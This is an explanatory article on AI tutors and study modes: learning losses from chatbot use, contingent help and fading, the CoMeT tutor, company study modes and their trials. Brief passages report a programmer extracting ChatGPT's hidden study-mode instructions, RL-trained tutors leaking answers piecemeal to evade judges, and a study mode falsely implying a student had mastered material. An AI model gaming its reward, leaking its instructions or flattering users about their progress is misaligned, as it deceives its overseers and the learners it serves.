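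In a study in China, Strömberg and colleagues concluded that 81% of AI users were probably outsourcing their homework, because they finished it exceptionally fast and scored well on it. These students accounted for most of the exam losses. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users lost little, and they had not been stronger pupils beforehand. They may have been more conscientious, which exam records don't measure.

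In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), adults solved positions in the board games Connect Four and Othello with an AI coach that knew the best move and would give it on request. They then faced similar positions alone. In Othello, players whose messages more often explained their own thinking did better alone (a correlation of 0.36). Those who more often asked what to play did worse alone (−0.22), although they had done better with the coach.

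The players who explained their thinking in at least 40% of their messages also beat a group that had never had a coach, by an average of 1.78 discs on a 64-square board, but the coached players as a whole did not. These are correlations, and people who enjoy thinking about a position may both say more about it and play better. Li, Bianchi and colleagues tried to allow for this by adjusting for players' first unaided move and self-rated skill. The adjustment made little difference to the result, but both are crude measures of ability.

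The way people ask the AI for help also affects the help they get. In a test using rewritten versions of real messages, asking for the next move made the AI more likely to give the answer, while asking about the previous move made it more likely to describe the position. Nobody has yet shown that teaching people to ask differently would make them better players.

### Stakes and time

What students stand to gain probably affects how they use the chatbot. Fischer and colleagues paid students for each correct answer on the test and nothing for what they did while studying, so a student who let the tutor do the thinking would have earned less. Chinese pupils got homework marks, and a chatbot could raise those at once. Their entrance exams mattered far more but were months or years away. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, where people solved fewer problems after losing their assistant,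 nobody earned more for solving more of them. This explanation fits the results fairly well, but none of these trials varied the stakes while keeping everything else the same.

Delaying the test may make little difference after a single session. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 55 students who programmed with or without ChatGPT. Right after the session, 85% of those who had worked alone could accurately recall a line of their code, against 48% of those who had used ChatGPT. The overall gap in what the two groups remembered was unchanged 48 hours later, which suggests that the ChatGPT users had learned less during the session and did not forget any faster.

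With repeated use, the harm can grow over months. In the Chinese data, the loss on monthly exams was small in the first month and took about six months to reach its full size. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that pupils needed time to learn how to outsource their homework, whereas the Turkish pupils had a chatbot already loaded with the practice questions. Gaps may also add up as later topics build on earlier ones. A trial that lasts an afternoon would miss such gradual effects, and none of these trials has compared open and guarded versions of the same chatbot over a whole school year.

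## Withdrawing help as skill grows

A tutor that never gives answers can still leave a pupil dependent on its hints. GPT Tutor's hints, for example, raised practice grades in the Turkish trial but not exam grades. A pupil who can solve 3(x + 2) = 21 only after a reminder about the brackets will get stuck without it. The tutor therefore has to give her less help as she improves, which designers call *fading*. Designers have to decide which help to reduce, how quickly, and what the pupil must do before they reduce it.

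### The contingent shift rule

The standard rule comes from research on adults teaching young children. David Wood (2021), in *The Why?*, the text of a talk from 2002, describes five levels of help with the block pyramid from the 1976 study of tutoring:

1. General encouragement, such as "you have a go".
2. A specific suggestion, such as looking for the next biggest blocks.
3. A specific suggestion, with the tutor also pointing.
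4. A choice between two options.
5. A demonstration of the next step.

Under the *contingent shift rule*, the tutor gives more help when the child fails and less when the child succeeds. If a child can't follow a suggestion to look for the next biggest blocks, the tutor points to them. If that works, the tutor uses only words the next time. Each offer of help is a guess about how much the child needs, and the child's response shows whether the guess was right.

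Wood, Heather Wood and David Middleton tested the rule in 1978 by having a tutor teach small groups of children in different ways. Children taught by the rule could afterwards build more of the pyramid alone than children who had received only demonstrations or only spoken instructions.

Wood says tutors often don't follow the rule, even though it sounds easy. They tend to repeat themselves and add more detail, which can make the message harder to understand. They also have to remember how much help they gave last time and resist the urge to place the block themselves. If the child ignores a suggestion but does something just as useful, the tutor has to decide whether that counts as a failure.

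Software can easily record the last hint it gave. *Help seeking, learning and contingent tutoring* (Wood and Wood, 1999) describes QUADRATIC, a program with five levels of help that taught 14- and 15-year-olds to expand (x + n)². If a pupil succeeded after a level 3 hint, the program would next offer level 2. If she asked for more help instead, it went to level 4.

QUADRATIC couldn't detect whether a silent pupil was thinking or stuck, so it gave hints only on request. This disadvantages pupils who don't realise they need help. Among the 20 pupils who knew the least algebra, those who tended to ask for help instead of risking a mistake remembered more. That is only a correlation in a small group, and the study of 38 students described earlier found the reverse for students with very little skill.

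If a tutor adjusts help one level at a time and a pupil isn't learning, her level of help will drift until she succeeds about half the time, because the moves up and down then cancel out. It will stay near that level until she improves, so the tutor can follow the rule perfectly for a whole term without ever withdrawing its help.

*Scaffolding in teacher-student interaction* (Van de Pol, Volman and Beishuizen, 2010) lists contingency, fading and the transfer of responsibility as the three key characteristics of scaffolding. Contingency, which means adjusting help to what the learner has just shown, is separate from fading, which means reducing help over time. In the transfer of responsibility, the learner takes over the tutor's part of the work, such as choosing the next step and checking the result.

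### Contingent help in a classroom

Van de Pol and colleagues tested contingent help in Dutch schools in 2015. Thirty teachers taught 768 students, aged 12 to 15, about the European Union in small groups. Seventeen learned to find out what students understood before helping them. The share of exchanges in which these teachers gave contingent help rose from about 50% to about 80%, while the other teachers stayed between 30% and 40%.

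According to Hou and colleagues' summary of the result, highly contingent support improved achievement only when help was infrequent. When help was frequent, students learned more from less contingent support. Finding out what students understand takes time, so the trained teachers left each group alone for about ten minutes between visits, up from five.

The evidence for this pattern is fairly weak. Contingent help did not raise scores overall on either test. The pattern appeared on only one test, and only after the researchers adjusted for how hard students said they had worked. Because a teacher's help can itself change how hard students work, that adjustment could produce a misleading result. If the pattern is real, it matters for chatbots, which reply to every message and so give help much more often than a teacher with seven groups to visit.

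### Fading worked examples

A tutor can also fade help by leaving more and more steps out of worked examples. The psychologists Alexander Renkl and Robert Atkinson studied *backward fading*, which removes the last step first. A pupil learning to solve equations with brackets might get these four problems in a row:

| Problem | Remove the brackets | Subtract | Divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2(x + 5) = 18 | 2x + 10 = 18 | 2x = 8 | x = 4 |
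| 5(x + 1) = 30 | 5x + 5 = 30 | 5x = 25 | *pupil* |
| 3(x + 4) = 30 | 3x + 12 = 30 | *pupil* | *pupil* |
| 4(x + 3) = 40 | *pupil* | *pupil* | *pupil* |

The student only reads the solution to the first problem. In the second she has to do the last step, dividing 25 by 5, and by the fourth she does every step herself. Because she starts with the last step, her first attempts build on correct work, and an early mistake can't spoil the rest of the solution.

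In experiments that Renkl, Atkinson and colleagues published in 2002, students who studied faded examples did better on similar problems than students who alternated between complete examples and whole problems. Two years later, they found that it mattered little whether the gaps started at the beginning or the end. Students learned most about the steps they filled in themselves. Backward fading may therefore work poorly for the pupil who writes 3x + 2 = 21, because the step she gets wrong is the last to be left blank. Once she has seen a few examples, a tutor that has identified her mistake could leave that step blank and fill in the others.

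The table follows a *fixed* schedule, in which every student loses the same worked steps at the same time. An *adaptive* schedule removes a worked step only after the student shows that she understands it. Researchers built both into a geometry version of the Cognitive Tutor, where students had to give a reason for every step, including those the tutor had already worked out. The adaptive version used knowledge tracing to follow each student's answers and reasons, and removed worked steps as the student improved.

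In *The Expertise Reversal Effect and Worked Examples in Tutored Problem Solving*, Salden, Aleven and colleagues (2010) tested three versions of a tutor in a laboratory and a classroom. They conclude that students learned most with adaptive fading, less with fixed fading and least when they solved every problem with the standard tutor.

In *Does learning from worked-out examples improve tutored problem solving?*, Renkl, Schwonke and colleagues give figures for what appear to be the same two experiments. In the classroom, students with adaptive fading scored 0.96 SD higher on a delayed test than those who solved every problem, but that comparison included only about 22 students. Among the 57 students in the laboratory, those with adaptive fading scored roughly 0.6 SD higher than the other two groups combined, on both the immediate and delayed tests. Because the groups were combined, we can't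 tell how much better adaptive fading was than fixed fading.

Fixed fading has produced weaker results. In four other experiments from the same project, Renkl and colleagues compared it with having students solve every problem. Fixed fading improved test scores in only one experiment, on questions about concepts, though students finished sooner in two. So a fixed schedule may save time, while the evidence for adaptive fading is promising but comes from small groups.

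### Feedback and robots in motor learning

Researchers who study movement have worked on the same problem, with the advantage that they can measure errors precisely. In 1984 Alan Salmoni, Richard Schmidt and Charles Walter proposed that feedback after every attempt guides people towards the right movement, but that people may come to rely on it instead of learning to notice their own errors. This became known as the *guidance hypothesis*.

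Winstein and Schmidt (1990) tested the effect of reducing feedback by having people practise moving a lever in a set pattern. One group received feedback on their accuracy after every attempt. The other received it often at first and then less and less, for half of their attempts overall. The two groups did about equally well during practice, but the second group was more accurate when tested a day later without feedback.

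Later experiments have had less clear results. Brad McKay and colleagues pooled them in 2022 and found the evidence too weak to establish that less frequent feedback generally helps. The guidance hypothesis is still a plausible reason to be wary of constant feedback, but cutting feedback in half may not improve learning.

Rehabilitation robots help during the movement itself, for example by pushing a patient's arm towards a target after a stroke. Jeremy Emken, James Bobrow and David Reinkensmeyer (2005) developed a rule for giving only as much help as the patient needs, an approach called *assist-as-needed* control:

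next help = f × last help + g × error

Here f is a fraction below 1, so the robot keeps only part of its previous help, and g is the help it adds for each unit of error. Suppose f is 0.8, g is 2 newtons (N, a unit of force) per centimetre, and the robot starts by pushing with 20 N.

| Attempt | Help | Patient misses by | Help on the next attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 N | 3 cm | 0.8 × 20 + 2 × 3 = 22 N |
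| 2 | 22 N | 1 cm | 0.8 × 22 + 2 × 1 = 19.6 N |
| 3 | 19.6 N | 0 cm | 0.8 × 19.6 + 2 × 0 = 15.7 N |

The robot pushes harder after a large miss but less hard after a small one, because it then removes more of its old help than it adds. If the patient keeps hitting the target, the help falls by about half every three attempts. If the patient always misses by 2 cm, the help settles at 20 N, where the robot adds and removes 4 N on each attempt.

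The fraction f matters because patients tend to do less when a robot will do the work. If f were 1, the robot's help would never fall. Once it pushed hard enough to hit the target, there would be no error, and it would keep pushing just as hard even if the patient stopped trying. Eric Wolbrecht and colleagues (2008) therefore added a similar term to an arm robot for stroke patients, so that its force decayed whenever their errors were small. A year later, Laura Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer reviewed robotic training and found few experiments that compared such strategies directly, so the reasoning for the rule was stronger than the evidence that it improved recovery.

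A tutor could borrow the idea by starting each session with slightly less help than the last one and adding more only if mistakes increase. The formula would be hard to copy exactly, because the error in an answer like 3x + 2 = 21 can't be measured in centimetres.

### How CoMeT raises and lowers its help

Most language-model tutors give a fixed level of help. Hou and colleagues built CoMeT, a tutor for Python programming, to apply the contingent shift rule during a conversation. It runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic.

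One of its tasks is to write a program that calculates bus fares, with a surcharge for travel "before 9am or from 5pm onwards". Before writing it, a programmer has to settle details such as whether 9:00 counts as peak time and which fare a passenger aged exactly 13 pays. Hou and colleagues listed these *decision points* in advance for each task. CoMeT tracks which decisions the learner has settled and, separately, how much help it is giving.

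When a learner asks for help with a decision, or asks CoMeT to write the program, it can ask about the decision three times before it gives way:

1. It names the decision and points to where the answer can be found.
2. It asks again with a more specific hint.
3. It works through a similar decision in a different problem and asks the learner to apply the same reasoning.

If none of this works, CoMeT *concedes* the decision. It makes that one choice for the learner, explains why, and continues. If the learner uses the help at any point, it goes straight back to the first level. (The main text of the paper describes three asks, but the prompts printed in its appendix include a version that concedes after two.)

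Suppose a learner is planning the bus-fare program:

| What the learner does | What CoMeT does next | Level of help |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a finished plan | Asks whether 9:00 is peak time and points to the words "before 9am" | 1 |
| Asks for the plan again | Asks whether 9:00 itself comes before 9 | 2 |
| Says she doesn't know | Describes a shop with free delivery above $50, where a $50 order still pays for delivery, and asks what that means for her rule | 3 |
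| Decides that 9:00 is off-peak | Asks which fare a 13-year-old pays | 1 |

If she still hadn't decided about 9:00, CoMeT would have treated it as off-peak and left the other decisions to her. QUADRATIC would have gone from level 3 to level 2 after her success. CoMeT's drop to level 1 shows sooner whether she can manage the next decision with little help, but it is also more likely to give her too little.

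CoMeT also has to judge whether a message shows that the help worked. It first checks the learner's messages and work against patterns its designers wrote for each decision. If that is inconclusive, the language model gives a one-word judgement. If the result is still unclear, CoMeT treats a long enough message as a sign of progress.

### What happened when adults used it

Hou and colleagues had 131 adults complete three tasks, each with a different tutor. One was CoMeT, another only asked questions, and the third answered or wrote code as soon as the learner asked. CoMeT and the question-only tutor had a safety rule that provided help if learners said they were giving up or stayed stuck too long.

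| | CoMeT | Question-only tutor | Tutor that answers at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the tutor surrendered the full answer | 6.1% | 16.0% | 59.5% |
| Sessions in which the tutor put a plan or code, whole or partial, into the learner's workspace | 48.1% | 9.2% | 23.7% |
| Average frustration, out of 5 | 2.44 | 2.73 | 2.02 |
| Average effort, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.34 | 2.98 |

The 6.1% makes CoMeT look stricter than it was, because Hou and colleagues counted the full answer as given away by CoMeT or the question-only tutor only when the safety rule came into effect. A learner could get several decisions from CoMeT one at a time without the session being counted. CoMeT also wrote more code than either of the other tutors, averaging 25 lines per session. The comparison therefore shows that learners who could get help in pieces were less likely to reach the point of giving up, but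 not that CoMeT gave less help than the question-only tutor.

Learners put in about as much effort with CoMeT as with the question-only tutor, and found it somewhat less frustrating. But when asked at the end which tutor had frustrated them most, as many chose CoMeT as chose the question-only tutor. The analysis left out 31 of the 162 people who started, most of whom had completed no task. If some of them quit out of frustration, the averages understate how frustrating the tutors were.

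Hou and colleagues examined 515 occasions on which CoMeT reduced its help. Only 282 of these followed the learner answering its question. On many of the others, the learner had pasted in a revised plan or program instead. To judge whether each reduction was safe, Hou and colleagues checked whether CoMeT later had to concede a decision that was still open when it reduced help.

CoMeT later conceded 28.8% of the open decisions when the learner's message addressed the right decision, and 40.3% when it did not (95% confidence interval for the difference, 2 to 22 percentage points). Detailed explanations did no better than short replies. A learner who briefly confirmed the right decision was therefore a better candidate for less help than one who wrote a careful paragraph about the wrong one. Hou and colleagues recommend checking what a reply is about rather than how much it contains, which would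 mean replacing CoMeT's length test.

This is a sensible recommendation, but the 40.3% comes from only 72 decisions, and "safe" means only that CoMeT did not have to make the decision later in the same session. The experiment took place in one sitting and did not measure retention, so it can't show whether contingent help made anyone a better programmer. Hou and colleagues propose studying that over a whole course, with a delayed test that learners take without the tutor.

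### How fading goes wrong

Some tutors never withdraw their help. Woollaston and colleagues argue that generative AI makes this mistake easy, because it adapts to each message and so gives support that nobody has planned. They warn of *learned helplessness*, in which people stop trying because they no longer believe their efforts make a difference. A designer can check whether help is fading by counting hints. If a pupil gets every equation right but needs as many hints in the tenth session as in the first, her results depend on the tutor's help and she is probably not learning much.

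A tutor that overestimates a pupil's skill can also withdraw help too early, and the pupil immediately makes more mistakes. Fixed schedules are particularly likely to cause this because they remove the next step of help whether or not the pupil understood the last one. An adaptive tutor can restore that step.

A few extra mistakes don't prove that the tutor withdrew help too soon, since some difficulty in practice is desirable. A tutor that restores help after every mistake would rarely let the pupil work through one alone, and a designer who tries to keep accuracy high in every session will tend to withdraw help too late. A reasonable compromise is to restore help only after two or three failures on the same step, and to check that choice with a delayed test.

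Step-by-step help can also make learners dependent on the steps. *When Scaffolding Breaks* (Junho Myung, Hyunseung Lim and colleagues, 2026) studied a language model that supported school students writing in English as a foreign language. According to Hou and colleagues, the model's step-by-step support made students more accurate during the lesson, but less proficient students came to depend on it.

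One possible reason is that when a tutor supplies every step, students practise carrying out steps but never choosing them. The contingent shift rule could make this worse, because students who fail get more steps, and some may learn that failing is the quickest way to get them. The tutor therefore has to gradually withdraw the plan as well as the hints. Woollaston and colleagues give the example of an AI tutor that supplies a structure for the first paragraphs of an essay and removes it for the last ones. If the student can write the last paragraphs only after asking what each should contain, she still needs practice planning an essay.

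## Study modes in general-purpose chatbots

CoMeT is a research tool, but most students who use AI study with an ordinary chatbot. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations with Claude and found that the user was trying to learn in 70% of them, though that category can include looking up a single fact. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each added a *study mode* to their chatbots, a setting that makes the chatbot guide and question the user instead of answering at once.

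### What a chatbot does by default

*LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured how much help students get from a chatbot without a study mode. It sorted 14,637 chatbot replies to 203 students on an introductory AI course at an American university. The students could use the chatbot for programming assignments but not in exams. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and its only standing instruction was "You are a helpful assistant."

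| What the reply did | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Solved the task | 55.2% |
| Explained an approach that the student still had to apply | 40.3% |
| Gave a hint, such as where the error was | 0.3% |
| Asked the student to reason or try | 2.0% |
| Gave no real help with the task | 2.2% |

The true share of full solutions was probably even higher. Lee and colleagues used a language model to sort the replies, and when they checked a sample by hand, they found that the model had mislabeled solutions as explanations much more often than the reverse.

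Students most often asked the chatbot to write something else after it gave a full solution, and most often asked about a concept after it gave an explanation. The replies may have influenced what they asked next, but a student who wants a whole program written will probably send several such requests in a row however the chatbot responds.

The level of help students got barely predicted their exam scores. Their earlier marks and the kinds of messages they sent explained between 12% and 30% of the variation in scores, depending on the exam. Adding the average level of help explained only one or two percentage points more, which could easily be chance. This is weak evidence that the level of help doesn't matter, because almost every student got a lot of it. The chatbot gave only 43 hints in two semesters, too few for Lee and colleagues to find out whether hints work better than solutions.

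### What the companies launched

Anthropic was the first to add a study mode, including a learning mode in Claude for Education, its version of Claude for universities, in April 2025. For example, Claude might ask "How would you approach this problem?" instead of solving it (Campus Technology, *Anthropic Launches Claude for Education*, 2025). Anthropic opened the mode to all users on 14 August, according to Nest's *I Tested Three Different AI "Study" Modes* (2025). Users turn it on from a menu of writing styles (VentureBeat, *Anthropic takes on OpenAI and Google with new Claude AI features*).

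Anthropic also added two styles to Claude Code, its tool for writing and editing programs. In the explanatory style, Claude Code explains its choices as it works. In the learning style, it also leaves some short pieces of code for the user to write and marks where they go. This is rather like filling in a missing step in a worked example, but the user does it in their own project.

ChatGPT's study mode followed on 29 July 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes a mix of questions, hints and quizzes. The chatbot adjusts these to the user's level by asking about it and drawing on earlier chats. OpenAI designed the mode with college students in mind but released it to both free and paying users. It is still available in late 2026, and OpenAI's help page lists it for every plan and every ChatGPT model.

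Google launched Guided Learning in its Gemini chatbot eight days after study mode. According to Heymans's *Guided Learning in Gemini* (2025), it breaks a problem into steps, asks open-ended questions and adds diagrams, videos and quizzes. Tech & Learning's review *Gemini’s Guided Learning Mode From Google AI* (updated July 2026) calls it one of the best AI tutors the reviewer has come across and notes that it is free.

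### Building a study mode from written instructions

Study mode began as ordinary ChatGPT with extra instructions, which OpenAI wrote with teachers and other education experts. ChatGPT reads them before the user's first message. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *OpenAI: Introducing study mode*, got ChatGPT to print them by asking, and got the same text each time he tried a different approach. Among other things, they tell the model to:

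- ask about the user's goals or school year, and aim for a 10th-grade level (age 15 to 16) if the user doesn't say
- connect new ideas to what the user already knows
- use questions, hints and small steps so that the user finds the answer
- check after hard parts that the user can restate or use the idea
- mix explanations with activities, such as having the user teach the model
- keep replies short.

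One rule, in capitals, is "DO NOT DO THE USER'S WORK FOR THEM." Most of these rules fit the research on tutoring fairly well. But none of the rules Willison quotes requires the model to give less help as the user improves, so a student could get as many hints at the end of term as at the start.

OpenAI chose to run study mode on written instructions because they are quick to write and change. It accepted that this would lead to "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations", and said it would train study mode's behaviour into its main models once it knew what worked. In March 2026 it still described study mode as running on written instructions.

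Chatbots tend to follow such instructions less closely as a conversation gets longer. A language model writes each reply in response to all the text so far. The instructions make up most of that text at the start but only a small part after an hour, when the rest may include a tired student asking for the answer five times. If the model has already given one answer away, that reply becomes an example for it to follow. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had chatbots with standing instructions talk to each other and found that they drifted noticeably from them within eight rounds. Newer models follow instructions much better, so the drift is probably slower now.

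Instructions can also fail in the first reply, because they leave much to the model's judgement. For example, a rule against doing the user's work doesn't settle whether the model may write a sample opening sentence for an essay. *TeachLM* (2025), which presents a rival approach based on training, argues that no set of instructions, however long, could fully describe good teaching.

### How the modes behave in reviewers' tests

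The same study mode instructions can lead one model to tutor a student and another to just give the answer. In *First Impressions of ChatGPT's Study Mode*, Furze gave the newly released mode an advanced school mathematics problem. o3, a reasoning model for paying users, replied with a short prompt to recall related topics, while GPT-4o, the default for free users, solved the problem much as it did with study mode off. OpenAI has since replaced both models, but students on different plans may still get different tutoring.

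Furze also asked for help with the word "synecdoche". The chatbot asked several questions and then gave a quiz, without waiting for a reply. Edtech Insiders' *Study Modes* found similar behavior in all three companies' modes in 2025. They asked more than one question at a time and tended to answer short questions with at least 150 to 200 words, or about a minute of speech.

A later test had more mixed results. Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT’s Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026) describes a writing teacher who posed as a student. Asked to write 0.000084 in scientific notation, he deliberately gave the exponent as −7 instead of −5. Study mode caught the mistake and took him through the steps. It did worse with an essay on social media. It said it wouldn't write the essay, but then offered a list of arguments to choose from and a thesis statement with three blanks to fill in. When he submitted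 an opening paragraph, it gave fair criticism, then rewrote the paragraph as an "example" that a student could paste straight into the essay. In several sessions it also implied that he had mastered material he hadn't.

The difference between the two subjects makes sense. A maths problem has an answer to withhold, so the model can fairly easily detect when it is about to give too much away. In an essay, choosing the arguments is part of the skill, so a model that supplies them can do some of the student's work while appearing only to help them start.

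*TeachLM* reports tests of all three modes on topics from quadratic equations to Latin. None spent much time finding out what the student knew or wanted. When the student was confused, Claude and Gemini repeatedly rephrased the question instead of looking for the cause, while ChatGPT gave answers away with little prompting. The tests were informal and run by people with a competing model, but the Edutopia reviewer found a similar problem with diagnosis when study mode gave him easy questions for a high-school photosynthesis test.

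Even a study mode that works as intended helps only while it is on. OpenAI advertises that users can turn study mode off in the middle of a conversation. Maginative's *Google Launches Guided Learning for Gemini, Joining the AI Tutor Arms Race* points out that Gemini's users can go back to direct answers just as easily. A student stuck on 3(x + 2) = 21 can therefore turn the mode off and get the answer, x = 5. Furze suggests that schools might one day be able to lock students into study mode, though students could still open another chatbot.

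### Training a model to tutor

Google took a different route from OpenAI. According to Heymans, who runs its learning products, Google set up a team in 2022 and found that better instructions alone did not make a good learning tool. It then built *LearnLM*, a family of models with extra training in how to teach, and in 2025 moved those abilities into Gemini.

LearnLM still takes written instructions. Its training included examples of teaching paired with instructions about how to teach, so a developer can ask for a particular style and expect the model to keep to it. The training therefore complements written instructions, mostly by making the model more likely to follow them.

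Examples of good tutoring are scarce and expensive to collect. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, avoided the need for them by having a model learn from its own attempts to teach. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The process works like this:

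1. A small language model, the tutor, discusses a maths problem with another language model that plays the student. They do this eight separate times for each problem.
2. After each conversation, the student tries the problem several times, and the program records the share of correct answers.
3. Other language models act as judges. They reject the conversation if the tutor gave away the solution or was unhelpful.
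4. The program scores each conversation and adjusts the tutor to favour what it did in the better ones.

The score, or reward, is:

reward = share of correct answers + (accepted − 1) × λ

Here "accepted" is 1 if every judge accepts the conversation and 0 if any judge rejects it. The researchers choose λ (lambda), the tutor's penalty for a rejected conversation.

Suppose that in one conversation the tutor states the answer, and the student then gets 9 tries out of 10 right. In another, the tutor only gives hints, and the student gets 4 out of 10 right. With no penalty, the rewards are 0.9 and 0.4, so the tutor learns to state answers. When the penalty λ is 0.5, both conversations earn 0.4. At 0.75, the first earns 0.15, and the tutor learns to give hints. When λ is above 1, a rejected conversation earns less than an accepted one, however well the student does.

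The table shows what happened on 500 new problems. It includes the model before training and two other companies' models for comparison.

| Tutor | Rise in student's success rate | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| Trained, λ = 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| Trained, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| Trained, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
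| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o, instructed to tutor | 33.1 points | 35.2% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 points | 0.9% |

A tutor rewarded only for the student's success gave away the solution nine times out of ten. Adding a penalty of 0.75 cut this to about one in ten and kept 70% of the rise in success. The penalty did not control this behavior very precisely, though, since tutors trained with penalties of 1 and 1.25 gave away the solution more often than the one trained with 0.75. Some tutors trained with a low penalty gave away the solution in pieces, through questions such as "2+3=?"

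LearnLM scores poorly in the middle column, and Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that it may withhold too much help. But the student's success rate measures assisted performance. The student model retries the same problem with the whole conversation, including the tutor's hints, still available. It also can't learn from practice, because nothing in it changes between conversations. A tutor that leaves the hard step to the student will score badly on this measure even if a real pupil would learn from taking that step.

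Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring real learning would require a delayed test on new problems, and that they never tried their tutor with people. An easy improvement would be to test the simulated student on a different problem of the same kind, so that a leaked answer would at least be of no use.

This sort of training harms a model's other abilities less than some alternatives do. A model trained with a stricter version, which gave a fixed negative reward for any conversation a judge rejected, scored 73.6% on a standard set of maths problems, down from 75.4% before training. Training the same model to imitate approved tutoring conversations instead cut its score to 66.0%.

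Special training may still matter less than the quality of the underlying model. *PEARL* (2026) describes a newer tutor that also learned from simulated students. In blind comparisons, experienced teachers preferred it to its untrained version and two other tutoring models 66% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. But they preferred two general-purpose models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, to this tutor, although Google had built LearnLM's training into Gemini by then. Teachers' preferences are also only a rough guide to what pupils would learn.

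### OpenAI's trial of study mode

None of the companies' published trials compared a study mode with the ordinary chatbot. Bastani and colleagues made a similar comparison in Turkey.

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a trial with over 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. OpenAI randomly assigned them to one of two versions of study mode or to a control group that used Google Search, YouTube and similar resources, with Google's AI summaries switched off. Each study session was meant to last 40 minutes, but some students used study mode much less. OpenAI therefore reported the *intention-to-treat effect*, which is the average effect of being offered a tool, whether or not students used it.

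In microeconomics, students with study mode scored about 15% higher than the control group, which would be 69 marks instead of 60, for example. In neuroscience, they scored slightly higher than the control group, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. OpenAI says that technical problems reduced the time some of them spent studying for that exam.

The microeconomics result is encouraging for students choosing between ChatGPT and a search engine. But ordinary ChatGPT might have produced the same gain, since students in Fischer and colleagues' experiment learned more from an economics text when they had an AI tutor that explained it on request. The result therefore isn't evidence that study mode teaches better than ordinary ChatGPT. There were only two exams, and their results differed, so it is hard to say how study mode would do in a third subject. OpenAI published these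 early results while its analysis was still under way.

### Google's trials in Britain and Sierra Leone

The British trial of LearnLM, which compared it with human tutors, also included pupils who got only a written hint. It involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five schools that used Eedi, an online maths platform. A pupil who got a question wrong received either a hint written in advance for that mistake or a chat with a tutor, and then tried the question again. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports these results:

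| Help | Corrected the mistake | Got the first question of the next unit right |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, supervised | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Pupils who chatted with LearnLM were almost 28 percentage points ahead of those with written hints when they retried the question they had just discussed, but only 10 points ahead on a question from the next topic. The smaller lead is better evidence of skill, because pupils answered that question before getting any help with it. A 10-point lead is still a good result, though some of it may come from the extra time they spent chatting.

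Qualified teachers checked every message before the pupil saw it, so the trial doesn't show how LearnLM would do alone. They sent 74.4% of the 3,617 messages unchanged and found only five factual errors. Of the changes they made, 44.3% adjusted the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had lost patience. One teacher described it trying to "dig a little deeper" with children who had got the answer and wanted to leave. Pupils might have learned less from an unsupervised version simply because more of them would have given up on it. Eedi also gave LearnLM the likely misconception behind each wrong answer, whereas the study modes have to infer it.

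Google then tested Guided Learning in ordinary lessons. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 classes at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Half the classes used Guided Learning in about half of their maths lessons for eight weeks, with two pupils sharing each device. The other classes had their usual lessons.

Classes with Guided Learning scored 0.26 SD higher on a maths test that an outside organisation wrote and ran. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be very small or very large. Google's LearnLM page highlights a different estimate, a gain of 0.38 SD for pupils who completed the intended 12 hours. The 0.26 figure is more useful to a school deciding whether to adopt the tool, because some of its classes will also fall short of 12 hours.

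Google equates the 0.26 SD gain over eight weeks with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress. The equivalent is so large because pupils in poorer countries typically gain little in a year, roughly 0.15 to 0.2 SD on these figures. In a school system where pupils progress faster, the same gain would equal far fewer months of progress.

The lesson plan for the Gemini classes had teachers set a goal, put pupils in pairs, lead a discussion and sum up. Teachers of both groups had the same training, but only the Gemini classes were supposed to follow this plan, so part of the gain may have come from the plan rather than from Gemini. Google itself describes the result as the effect of the whole package.

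Pupils who started with stronger maths gained more, by about 0.2 SD for each standard deviation in their starting level, which suggests that the weakest pupils gained little or nothing. Google suspects that low motivation, weak reading and unfamiliarity with computers held them back. They may also have known too little to answer the chatbot's questions, like the students in earlier research who could not use the hints they were given.

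Google set up the accounts so that pupils could not leave Guided Learning. Gemini gave a direct solution in only 2.1% of its messages. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports that the share of questions seeking a solution fell from 25% in the first week to 10% in the last. Pupils may have come to prefer working things out, or may just have learned that asking for solutions didn't work. The technical report puts answer-seeking at only 5% of conversations over the whole trial, so this figure and the weekly ones must count different things.

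*Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* (Khawar, Roman Munoz and Valdes Aspillaga, 2026) is a registered trial of Guided Learning in science lessons in India, so more results should follow. There seems to be no published trial of Claude's learning mode.

### Measuring learning from conversations

OpenAI concluded from its own trial that a single exam score misses too much, such as whether students become more persistent or less motivated over time. With the University of Tartu in Estonia and Stanford's SCALE Initiative, it developed the *Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite*, a set of tools for following the same students over months. One tool searches conversations, with names removed, for moments when a student is trying to learn. Another scores whether the student achieved the goal and how well the chatbot taught. A third tracks changes in each student's habits, such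 as planning work or persisting with a hard problem. Students also take standard tests of memory, creativity and critical thinking through ChatGPT, and schools can add exam scores if they have them. OpenAI and its partners are testing the suite with nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 in Estonia.

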